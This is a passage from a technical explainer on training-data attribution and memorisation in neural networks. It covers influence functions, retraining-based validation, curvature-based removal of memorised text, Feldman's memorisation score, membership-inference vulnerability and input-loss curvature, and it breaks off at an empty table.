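The Bayesian influence function replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance over posterior weights, and it reproduces the standard formula near a simple minimum. The posterior weights then have covariance H⁻¹/n, so the covariance between the loss on q and the loss on z is about ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Flat directions count for more because the sampled weights spread further along them. In the two-weight example, the weights' variance would be 1,000 times larger in the flat direction than in the steep one.

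Sampling also works where H has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* samples weights near those of one trained model, and reports that its estimates match the best classical ones and that the method scales to billions of weights. The method is most useful for a small number of detailed queries, because it skips the initial computation needed to approximate the Hessian. Since the samples stay near one set of trained weights, it still measures the effect of a local change, which can differ from the effect of retraining from scratch.

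Influence also changes during training, and a score calculated from the final weights can miss these changes. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that one example's influence on another could peak sharply or even change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. Experiments with a small model that learns a hierarchy of categories confirmed this. Suppose a model first learns what all birds have in common. At that stage, training on a sparrow helps it recognise a robin. Later, when the model is learning to tell species apart, the same sparrow could make it more likely to get the robin wrong. Hoogland also found changes in influence between individual tokens (words or parts of words) that coincided with known stages in the development of language models.

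### Tests against retraining in 2026

Recent tests of influence estimates mostly use the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain on what remains, and compare the measured outputs with the sum of the estimated influences. The score is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over queries, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no correlation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the target as the expected output over repeated training runs and derives a correction for noise in the retrained models.

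Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times:

| Method | What it calculates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximate derivative through a few segments of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at the final weights | 0.26 |
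| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Influence functions contain some information about individual examples, but not enough to rank them reliably. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples from GPT-2's training data one at a time, using 50 random seeds and 2,550 training runs. After the noise was averaged out, one estimator reached a rank correlation of 0.36. *dattri-LLM* reports values between 0.40 and 0.66 for EK-FAC in three settings, measured against its own leave-one-out reference. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but none of these figures is close to the 0.999 for logistic regression.

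MAGIC's near-perfect score comes from a short fine-tuning run, so following the whole of training may not work as well over longer runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At the lower rate, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, and almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their agreement with retraining was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.99.

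Even an accurate ranking for one run may not apply to another. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the original ones. The types of text that mattered were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. An exact derivative for a single run can measure how a particular block affected a particular model over a short period, but it doesn't measure the average effect over training runs, which is usually what influence should mean for neural networks.

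### Why averaging flattens memorised directions

Researchers often find that the loss on a single memorised example is sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights make the model fail on it. This might seem to contradict the link between flat directions and high influence. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire (2025) resolved the conflict by separating the curvature of one example's loss from the curvature of the average loss.

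If one example among N has curvature c in some direction and the others have none, the average curvature in that direction is c/N. Suppose a network has memorised one of its 1,000 training examples in a direction where that example's loss has a curvature of 50. The average loss then has a curvature of only 0.05 there. In a direction that belongs to a shared mechanism, such as one for handling grammar, every example might have a curvature of 1, so the average is also 1. The memorised direction is therefore 50 times sharper than the shared one for the memorised example alone, but 20 times flatter for the whole dataset.

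The argument depends on different memorised examples using different directions. If all 1,000 used the same direction, their curvatures would add up and the average would be 50.

This is why high influence in weight space goes with low curvature of the average loss, the reverse of the usual association. The memorised example's own loss is sharp, but the example has a direction almost to itself, so its leverage is close to 1. Each example that uses the shared mechanism has a leverage of about 0.001 along the shared direction. Most of the memorised example's influence falls on itself, because other examples have almost no gradient along its direction and their predictions barely change when the weights move there.

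The evidence for sharpness at individual examples is less direct than the arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues cite two studies that measured curvature with respect to the input, not the weights. They say the distinction isn't important for their point, but it does matter for predicting influence.

### Removing the flat directions

If memorised text depends on flat directions, removing those directions should stop a model from reciting it while leaving shared abilities mostly intact. Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Their edit has four steps:

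1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model, and record the inputs a and output gradients b of the chosen layers.
2. Average these to get the K-FAC matrices A and G, and find the eigenvectors of each.
3. Rewrite each weight matrix as a sum of components, one for every pair of eigenvectors. The estimated curvature of a component is the product of its two eigenvalues.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

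For example, if G has eigenvalues of 10 and 1, and A has eigenvalues of 5 and 0.2, the four components have curvatures of 50, 5, 2 and 0.2. The largest makes up 87% of the total, so the edit would keep only that one.

The researchers edited three of the 32 layers in the model with 7 billion weights. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens from a memorised training text and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 3.4%, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of famous historical quotations. An existing method, which uses a list of memorised texts to learn which weights to switch off, left the model reciting 60% of the quotations. On ordinary text, the edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by about 20%.

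Its effect on other abilities varied:

| Type of task | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The results for facts fit the argument about shared directions. Accuracy barely changed for the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. When few texts support a fact, few examples contribute curvature to the directions that store it. But the ranking by frequency is approximate, because it came from an earlier model with different training data.

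Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may use a general but very precise procedure that ordinary text rarely needs. Either would produce low average curvature, so we can't tell whether a direction holds memorised content just because it is flat, meaning that the data as a whole barely constrain it.

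Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. The model reproduced 81.6% of these labels before the edit and 3.5% after it. The share of mislabelled images for which it gave the correct label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This is stronger evidence than the language results, because the researchers knew which examples the model could fit only by memorising them.

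It's less clear that the edit works because of curvature. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues removed the smallest components of the weight matrices using singular value decomposition, which doesn't measure curvature. In the 7-billion-weight language model, this suppressed recitation about as well as the curvature-based edit, with similar perplexity. They suggest that the two methods may remove some of the same directions. The curvature-based edit did better on quotations in a smaller language model and recovered more correct labels in the image classifier.

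The method also needed some known memorised texts to choose which layers to edit, and the suppressed text may return after further training. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes the method as "not yet mature" and says the edit can be heavy-handed. The experiment supports the claim that memorised content lies in flat directions. Most importantly, though, it removed directions from a trained model, not examples from its training data, so it doesn't measure the influence of any single example.

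### Where the separation weakens

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, examined the same idea in a smaller image classifier, where they could calculate the curvature of each layer without K-FAC. They used the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to its weights, as a stand-in for the Hessian. They mixed 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorise, into 50,000 ordinary photographs. When they kept only the 45 or so steepest directions in the first layer, the network's accuracy stayed close to its maximum on photographs but fell below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, the same procedure didn't separate the two groups at all.

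Mislabelled photographs were harder to separate than noise images. Correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs contributed to steep and flat directions of the first layer in the same proportions. The separation was clearer when the researchers measured curvature using only correctly labelled data, but that requires already knowing which labels are wrong. A mislabelled photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, so it probably shares many of its directions with correctly labelled dog photographs.

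Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether memorised examples have private directions. For one image at a time, they removed the directions to which the model's output for that image was most sensitive. Removing nine such directions for an ordinary photograph reduced accuracy on new photographs by only about one percentage point. But removing nine for a noise image reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to about 76%. The noise images therefore share some directions, so the c/N calculation, which assumes they share none, overestimates how flat their directions become.

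A linear model helps to show when removing flat directions is worthwhile. Bernstein and colleagues combined r useful features with d random ones, which act like a barcode: they identify individual examples but say nothing about the correct answer. Trained on n examples with noisy labels, the model uses the barcode to fit some of the noise. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards reduces the expected squared error on new data by the variance of the label noise times

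d / (n − r − d − 1).

With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is 11% of the noise variance. It approaches zero as the dataset grows, because the barcode has less chance correlation with the noise. The formula assumes we know which features are the barcode. If we have to identify them by their low curvature, we can mistake a weak but useful feature for one of them, and deleting it makes the model worse. When few labels are wrong, the best choice in this model is to delete nothing.

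Flat directions are also useful for adding new behaviour. *CurvDelta* (2026) restricts changes in a trained model's weights to directions where the loss on the behaviour to preserve has low curvature. The model can then learn or forget something specific with limited damage to that behaviour. The guarantee is local, so it weakens as the weights change more.

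## Memorisation: examples the rest of the data cannot predict

A network has memorised an example if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably have got it wrong otherwise. Unlike editing a trained model, retraining without the example tests this directly. In two standard image datasets, networks memorise about a third of the training images to a significant degree. A small fraction of those images clearly improve predictions on other images, but researchers have found no strong effect from the rest on any single test image.

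### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score of a training example as

chance of getting it right when trained with it − chance of getting it right when trained without it.

Both chances are averages over the randomness of training. The score is therefore the example's self-influence, measured in accuracy instead of loss. The chance of getting the example right when trained without it is its leave-one-out accuracy, which tells us how well the rest of the data predict the label. Large networks usually fit every training example, and for them the score simplifies to

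memorisation score = 1 − leave-one-out accuracy.

This matches the earlier rule for a model that fits every label exactly. Each example has leverage 1, so its influence on itself equals its leave-one-out error.

Feldman also shows that the expected average score over a training set equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A network that gets 100% of its training images right and 76% of new ones has an average score of about 0.24. A large gap therefore implies that the network has memorised many labels, although we can't tell which ones from the gap alone.

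The score depends only on whether the network's top answer is correct. If removing an example lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60 in every run, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the score is zero.

Three invented cases show what the score can and can't distinguish:

| Training image | Right when trained with it | Right when trained without it | Score | Likely effect on other images |
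|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow on a branch, labelled "bird" | 100% | 99% | 0.01 | Almost none |
| A bird seen from below in fog, labelled "bird" | 100% | 30% | 0.70 | Helps with similar photographs |
| A cat, labelled "chair" | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | Helps with nothing, and may harm predictions for similar cats |

The mislabelled cat comes from *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). It scores higher than the foggy bird, but a correctly labelled bird that looks like an aeroplane could also score close to 1.

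Deleting an example may not remove the model's ability to recognise it, as the sparrow shows. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars. A model retrained without two of the circles and one of the stars still classifies the deleted circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from the others, but it gets the deleted star wrong. Someone who asks a company to delete an ordinary photograph may therefore find that the retrained model recognises it as well as before.

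### Why fitting rare examples can lower test error

Fitting the mislabelled cat seems pointless, and the traditional advice is to limit a model's complexity so that it ignores such examples. Feldman argues that a learner sometimes has to fit them to achieve the lowest possible test error:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare.
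2. A learner often can't predict the label of a subpopulation until it has seen at least one member.
3. In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. If the rest of the data don't predict the label of such a singleton, the learner can get it right only by memorising it.
4. Some singletons come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all data. Memorising one of these improves accuracy on new data by up to about 1/n. Others come from far rarer subpopulations, and memorising them gains almost nothing.
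5. A single example doesn't reveal how common its subpopulation is. The learner can't select the useful singletons, so it does best by fitting them all.

Feldman considers a dataset of 1,000 examples drawn from a population whose subpopulations have only two frequencies. Half of the population is made up of 500 "atypical" subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half is made up of 500,000 "outlier" subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. On average, the dataset contains about 184 singletons from atypical subpopulations and 500 from outliers. If there are two possible labels and the learner guesses on all 684 singletons instead of fitting them, it gets about half of them wrong. The atypical ones add 184 × 0.001 × ½, or 9.2 percentage points, to its test error, and the outliers add only 0.025 points. Almost three-quarters of the memorised labels therefore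 barely improve accuracy, but a learner that doesn't memorise any loses about 9 points.

By the general theorem, a learner's expected test error exceeds the best achievable by at least τ times the number of singletons it fails to fit, where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appears once in the dataset. In the example above, τ is 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, a long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that guesses the singletons' labels from ten classes gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to a best achievable error of 15%.

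Even when some labels are wrong, the learner should still fit a singleton if its given label is more likely to be correct than any other. The expected error added by not fitting it is then multiplied by the difference between the probability of that label and that of the next most likely one. In a two-class problem, a label that is 80% likely to be right therefore gives 0.6 times the usual increase in error. But if the dataset contains many cats similar to the one labelled "chair", the learner can detect the mistake from their labels, so memorising it is unnecessary and can do harm.

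This argument doesn't involve function curvature. Feldman's basic model doesn't define a distance between inputs, and its examples are hard to predict because relevant data are missing, not because a function bends between neighbours. Both causes produce a large leave-one-out error, so we can't use a high memorisation score to distinguish them.

The argument also depends on the subpopulations' frequencies. If every frequency is either much higher or much lower than 1/n, ignoring the singletons adds almost nothing to the error.

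The most important assumption in Feldman's argument is that memorising one example changes predictions for the rest of its subpopulation, which Feldman calls "coupling". A network will almost never see exactly the same photograph twice, so changing its outputs only at the exact training inputs would not change its test accuracy. Coupling is natural for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Feldman proves it for linear classifiers when the subpopulations are sufficiently unrelated, but for deep networks it was only a plausible guess.

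Some indirect evidence came from differential privacy, which uses training methods that limit how much any single example can affect the model. Feldman cites accuracies of 98% with privacy and 99.2% without it on handwritten digits, and 82.7% and 92.8% on photographs of house numbers. The private models tended to fail on unusual images. However, these methods add noise throughout training, so we can't attribute the entire gap to a lack of memorisation.

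### Measuring the scores with thousands of networks

A direct test has to compare networks trained with and without each example. For 50,000 examples and a standard deviation below 0.1, this would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a much cheaper design:

1. Train several thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the training data.
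2. For each training image, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that didn't.
3. Subtract the share of the second group that classifies the image correctly from the share of the first.
4. To find the image's effect on a test image, make the same comparison using accuracy on the test image.

Every network contributes to the estimate for every image. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on any given image and 1,200 have not. Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They used 2,000 for ImageNet.

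The method measures influence in a dataset 30% smaller than the real one, where the remaining data predict each image less well. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3% test accuracy, compared with 76.1% for networks trained on the full dataset. If both sets of networks fit their training data completely, the estimated scores are about 0.04 too high on average. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) compared the estimates with actual leave-one-out training for 150 CIFAR-100 images and found close agreement. This check is rough because it trained only one network without each image.

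About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. High scores were much less common on MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples. Images with scores near 0 looked typical, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Different network architectures largely memorised the same images, especially when their accuracies were similar.

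Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with the highest memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for a random 32%. As a group, the memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random ones, even though they included the mislabelled images. The difference is modest, though, and the effect of removing roughly 400,000 images together is weak evidence of how much any one of them matters.

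The same pattern appears in text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) found that removing the most memorised examples hurt a small language model's accuracy more than removing random ones, on three classification tasks. In film reviews, the most memorised 10% of negative reviews contained 36% positive phrases on average, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. Many of these memorised reviews praised the film before criticising it. Zheng and Jiang estimated self-influence with influence functions instead of retraining, so their ranking is less reliable than the one for images, but they measured the accuracy losses by actually removing the data.

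### Do memorised images affect other predictions?

Feldman and Zhang tested coupling directly by searching for pairs of training and test images from the same class. In each pair, the training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raise the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
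| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended strongly on a single training image, as the long-tail argument predicts. The training and test images in a pair usually looked alike. Effects above 40 points almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were not from the same series.

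The researchers then removed all the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs at once and retrained 100 times. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 affected test images, which account for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost. This is the best evidence that a network can memorise an example and also use it to predict others. But the benefit was mostly limited to a few similar photographs, and accuracy on the rest of the test set barely changed.

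Most memorised images showed no such effect. The 1,015 pairs contain at most 1,015 different training images, less than 6% of the 18,099 that scored above 0.25. The other 94% may still be useful, because the test set is small. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images, so this experiment would miss most memorised images even if all of them were useful in Feldman's sense. It would also miss any image that helps many test images by less than 15 points each.

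A further experiment shows that memorisation takes place mostly in the layers before the last. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The network that supplied the frozen features had already been trained on every image, and it had placed even the unusual ones close to others in their class. The last layer could therefore predict an image's label from its neighbours without having trained on that image.

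This complicates measuring neighbours by a network's features. We can use features learned without an example to test whether the other data predict it. But if the example helped to shape the features, it can look predictable because the network has memorised it.

### What a network learns late

Retraining a large model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers look for signs of memorisation within a single training run. One sign is how late the network learns an example, since networks tend to learn memorised examples last.

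The flat directions described earlier may explain this. In a linear model with squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the average curvature along that direction. In the earlier example, the curvature was 1 along the shared direction and 0.05 along the memorised one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps along the shared direction and about 138 along the memorised one.

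A network may learn an example, forget it and learn it again, so there may be no clear moment of learning. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* used the point after which the network always classified an image correctly, and found that this point closely tracked Feldman and Zhang's scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists an even simpler measure, which is how often the network is right during training.

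In *Towards Memorization Estimation*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) instead add up an example's loss over the whole training run. In their illustration, the loss on an easy photograph of a peacock drops quickly and stays low, while the loss on a hard one stays high for much longer, so its total is larger. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the average memorisation score of a group of examples can't exceed a constant times their average learning time, plus a small term. Groups that a network learns early must therefore have low scores on average, but it doesn't follow that examples learned late have high scores.

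In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (2026), Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues replaced the loss with its gradient with respect to the input, which measures how strongly small changes to the pixels would affect the loss. The sum of these gradients over training is the Cumulative Sample Gradient. Training already performs most of the computation needed for this sum, so the extra computation is negligible. The paper proves a bound that relates the sum to both memorisation and learning time, and reports a high correlation with Feldman and Zhang's scores.

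The gradients typically rise, peak and then decline during training, and the overall size of the weights peaks at the same time. Researchers can therefore stop at this peak without a separate validation set. With early stopping, the method takes up to 100,000 times less computation than Feldman and Zhang's scores. It is also about 140 times faster than input-loss curvature and 10 times faster than adding up losses.

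These methods are good for finding candidates, such as images to check for wrong labels, but they don't compare models trained with and without an example. A network might learn an image late because it first has to learn a complicated pattern that many images share. Removing that one image would then change very little.

### Predicting privacy risk from leverage and error

Memorisation can reveal who is in a dataset. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular record, such as a patient's scan. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model's loss on the record resembles. An example is vulnerable if training on it greatly changes the model's loss on it, so vulnerability is again a form of self-influence.

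Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, predict this vulnerability from leverage and error. In linear regression, if e is the leave-one-out error and h the leverage, training on the example reduces its squared error from e² to (1 − h)²e². The reduction is

e²(2h − h²).

In the earlier five-point example, raising a point's label by 5 gave a leave-one-out error of 5 wherever the point was. Training on the point at x = 3 lowers its squared error from 25 to 16. Training on the isolated point at x = 10 lowers its squared error from 25 to 0.1, so an attacker could tell much more easily that this point was in the training data.

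For data with normally distributed inputs, Dorseuil and colleagues also calculate the expected reduction for a given example when the other examples vary at random. It is approximately

2 × (distance of the label from the true line)² × (distance of the input from the centre)² / (n − p),

where n is the number of examples, p is the number of coefficients, and the distance of the input is relative to the spread of the data. The most vulnerable records therefore combine an unusual input with an unusual label, and the risk to each record falls as the dataset grows.

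For deep networks, they apply the same idea to the last layer, using two estimates that need only one trained model: the influence function, and what they call the Newton estimate, which divides the influence function by 1 − h. Like the Memory-Perturbation Equation, both start from the training error and so rank the two points in the wrong order. Even the Newton estimate gives 8.0 at x = 3, where the true reduction is 9.0, and 3.0 at x = 10, where the true reduction is 24.9.

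The researchers trained 200 shadow models in each of eight settings to find which 1% of examples were actually most vulnerable. They then measured what share of these appeared in the top 5% of each ranking. A random ranking would be expected to include 5% of them. The table gives five of the settings.

| Data and model | Found by training loss | Found by Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, last layer only | 74% | 90% |
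| House prices, neural network | 52% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 24% | 37% |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned language model | 28% | 29% |

Leverage clearly adds information in the first four settings but hardly any for the fine-tuned language model. In another setting, where only the last layer of a language model was trained, the training loss did slightly better. Computing the new scores was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models.

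The method works on the last layer, although Feldman and Zhang found almost no memorisation there. They looked for changes between right and wrong answers, whereas this method can use small differences in loss. It would probably still miss an example that the network has moved into the middle of its class, because that example would have both low leverage and a low training error. This could be one reason it found only 37% of the most vulnerable images on CIFAR-100.

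Deleting the vulnerable records isn't a reliable solution. Dorseuil and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the most exposed examples made others vulnerable. The score's definition allows this, because removing an example can make its neighbours harder to predict.

### Memorised text and predictable text

Studies of language models often call a text memorised if the model can complete it from its opening words, even if the model could have done so without training on the text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model might complete with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name.

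Counterfactual memorisation solves this problem in the same way as Feldman's score. It compares how well models complete a text when their training data include it and when they don't. The measure takes too much compute for large models, because each text needs its own comparison models.

Tiwari and colleagues propose a test that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. It divides the probability of an ending after its own opening by the ending's average probability after random openings from the training data. Suppose two endings each have a probability of 0.02 after their own openings. If the average after random openings is 0.01 for one and 0.00001 for the other, their ratios are 2 and 2,000. A text counts as memorised only if the model is reasonably likely to produce the ending and the ratio is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold separately for each model, using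 endings known to be easy to predict.

To check the ratio, they chose 50 Wikipedia passages that ended in names, trained a small GPT-2 model on the full data, and retrained it without each passage in turn. The ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71. They then applied the test to Llama and OPT, two families of models with up to 13 billion weights. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the texts classed as memorised under the usual definition failed the new test. The share was highest for short endings made up of names. They also tested 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the training data, and about 40% of those that the model could complete had common endings.

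These percentages depend on the thresholds. For endings of four word pieces, the study's usual definition of memorised text included anything the model would produce at least 1% of the time, which is a low bar. The finding also applies only to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

The test can also overcount memorisation, because an ending that is rare in general can still be easy to predict from its opening. "Ouagadougou" is unlikely after a random passage but very likely after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", so it would have a high ratio. Yet if hundreds of other documents state the same fact, removing one would barely change the model's answer. Only retraining without a particular text can show whether the model learned the connection from it.

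## Input-loss curvature: a measurable stand-in for memorisation

In image classifiers, input-loss curvature is usually high for memorised images, and measuring it takes one training run instead of thousands. The evidence linking curvature to memorisation is mainly experimental. Two theorems also relate them, but both contain a constant that can be far larger than the quantity they bound.

### Measuring the curvature at one image

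Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure the curvature at a training image as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the image's loss with respect to its pixels.
2. Draw a random vector v with one entry per pixel value, each either 1 or −1.
3. Add 0.001 × v to the image and calculate the gradient again.
4. Subtract the first gradient from the second, and take the squared length of the difference.
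5. Repeat with about ten random vectors and average the results.
6. Do this after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and average over the whole of training.

If the loss were linear near the image, the two gradients would be equal and the result would be zero. In general, their difference is approximately 0.001 × Hv, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels. The average squared length of Hv over all sign vectors v is the sum of the squared entries of H. For example, if H has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v = (1, 1) gives Hv = (4, 3), with squared length 25, and v = (1, −1) gives Hv = (2, −1), with squared length 5. The average is 15, which equals 3² + 1² + 1² + 2².

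This total is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, or its squared norm. Other work uses the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues themselves and equals 5 in this example. The two can rank examples differently:

| Nonzero eigenvalues of H | Trace | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Ten of 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 18 |

The squared norm gives more weight to a few sharp directions, and the trace can miss curvature altogether when positive and negative eigenvalues cancel.

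With ten random vectors, each training step takes about ten times as long as usual. This still takes hundreds of times less compute than training Feldman and Zhang's 4,000 networks.

### Why curvature rises and then falls

For a classifier with two classes, let F be the logit of the correct class, p its probability, and g the gradient of F with respect to the input. The chain rule gives

Hessian of the loss = p(1 − p) × ggᵀ − (1 − p) × Hessian of F.

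The first term depends on how steep F is, and the second on its function curvature. In a ReLU network, F consists of straight pieces, so the second term is zero except at the kinks between them. A high input-loss curvature can therefore mean that the learned function is steep near the example, even if it hardly bends there. Both terms shrink towards zero as the model becomes confident.

The simplest case is F = ax, where x is the distance from the decision boundary and a is the steepness, which grows during training. The second derivative of the loss is then a²p(1 − p):

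| Steepness a | Curvature at distance 1 | Curvature at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.0000008 | 0.018 |

The curvature first rises because the function gets steeper, then falls because p approaches 1. The example closer to the boundary has a higher and later peak, so its average curvature over training is higher.

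Garg and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in real networks. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, and then fell. Early in training, the network moves images to the correct side of the boundary, and small changes to an image have a large effect on its loss. Afterwards, cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits apart, and the same changes have less and less effect. The curvature of validation images rose throughout training, because training never pushes those images away from the boundary.

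This may explain why memorised images have high curvature. If an image has close neighbours from another class, the network must change its output over a short distance to fit the image's label, so the function must be steep there. However, some images are hard to predict because nothing in the dataset resembles them. A network can fit such an image without a steep slope, so some memorised images of this kind may not have high curvature.

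### Agreement with memorisation scores

Garg and colleagues compared curvature with Feldman and Zhang's scores using cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists of scores entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' magnitudes as vectors. For a network trained with a small weight penalty, the similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Three other measures that take little compute had similarities between 0.51 and 0.61 on CIFAR-100, including learning time at 0.61.

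These numbers overstate the agreement because curvature and memorisation scores are almost never negative. The cosine similarity of unrelated lists is close to zero only if positive and negative products can cancel. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Replacing one of them with a single repeated number, which carries no information about the examples, raises the similarity to 0.87.

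The problem is worse when the comparison includes only highly memorised images. On the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores, the similarity was 0.90. But if these scores all lay between 0.7 and 1, for instance, giving every image the same curvature would produce a similarity of at least 0.98.

Cosine similarity can also understate agreement. Suppose memorisation scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a measure gives 1 to the most memorised 1% of images and 0 to the rest. The measure identifies the top 1% perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the memorisation scores is only 0.17.

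This matters for the main evidence for averaging over epochs. An earlier method by Garg and Roy measured curvature once, at the end of training, along a single adversarial direction (one chosen to increase the loss quickly). Its cosine similarity with the memorisation scores was 0.17. Using ten random directions at the end of training gave 0.18, so nearly all of the improvement to 0.82 comes from averaging over epochs rather than the choice of direction. But part of the improvement may reflect how curvature is distributed across images. When a few images account for almost all the curvature, cosine similarity is low even if the ranking is good. In the table above, the curvature of the closer example is 1.2 times that of the other at the start and over 20,000 times at the end.

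Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the figure describes the whole dataset, not individual images. A rank correlation would be more informative, because it doesn't change when we square the scores or take their square roots. Cosine similarity does change, and the method's description is ambiguous about squaring because the formula averages squared lengths while the pseudo-code averages the lengths themselves.

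### Wrong and contradictory labels

A test with deliberately wrong labels avoids these problems. Garg and colleagues randomly changed 1% to 10% of a dataset's labels, trained a network until it fitted all of them, and ranked the images by curvature. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% by chance. They compared curvature with forgetting time, which measures how quickly a network forgets an example while it trains on other data.

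| Dataset | Labels changed | Curvature | Forgetting time | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
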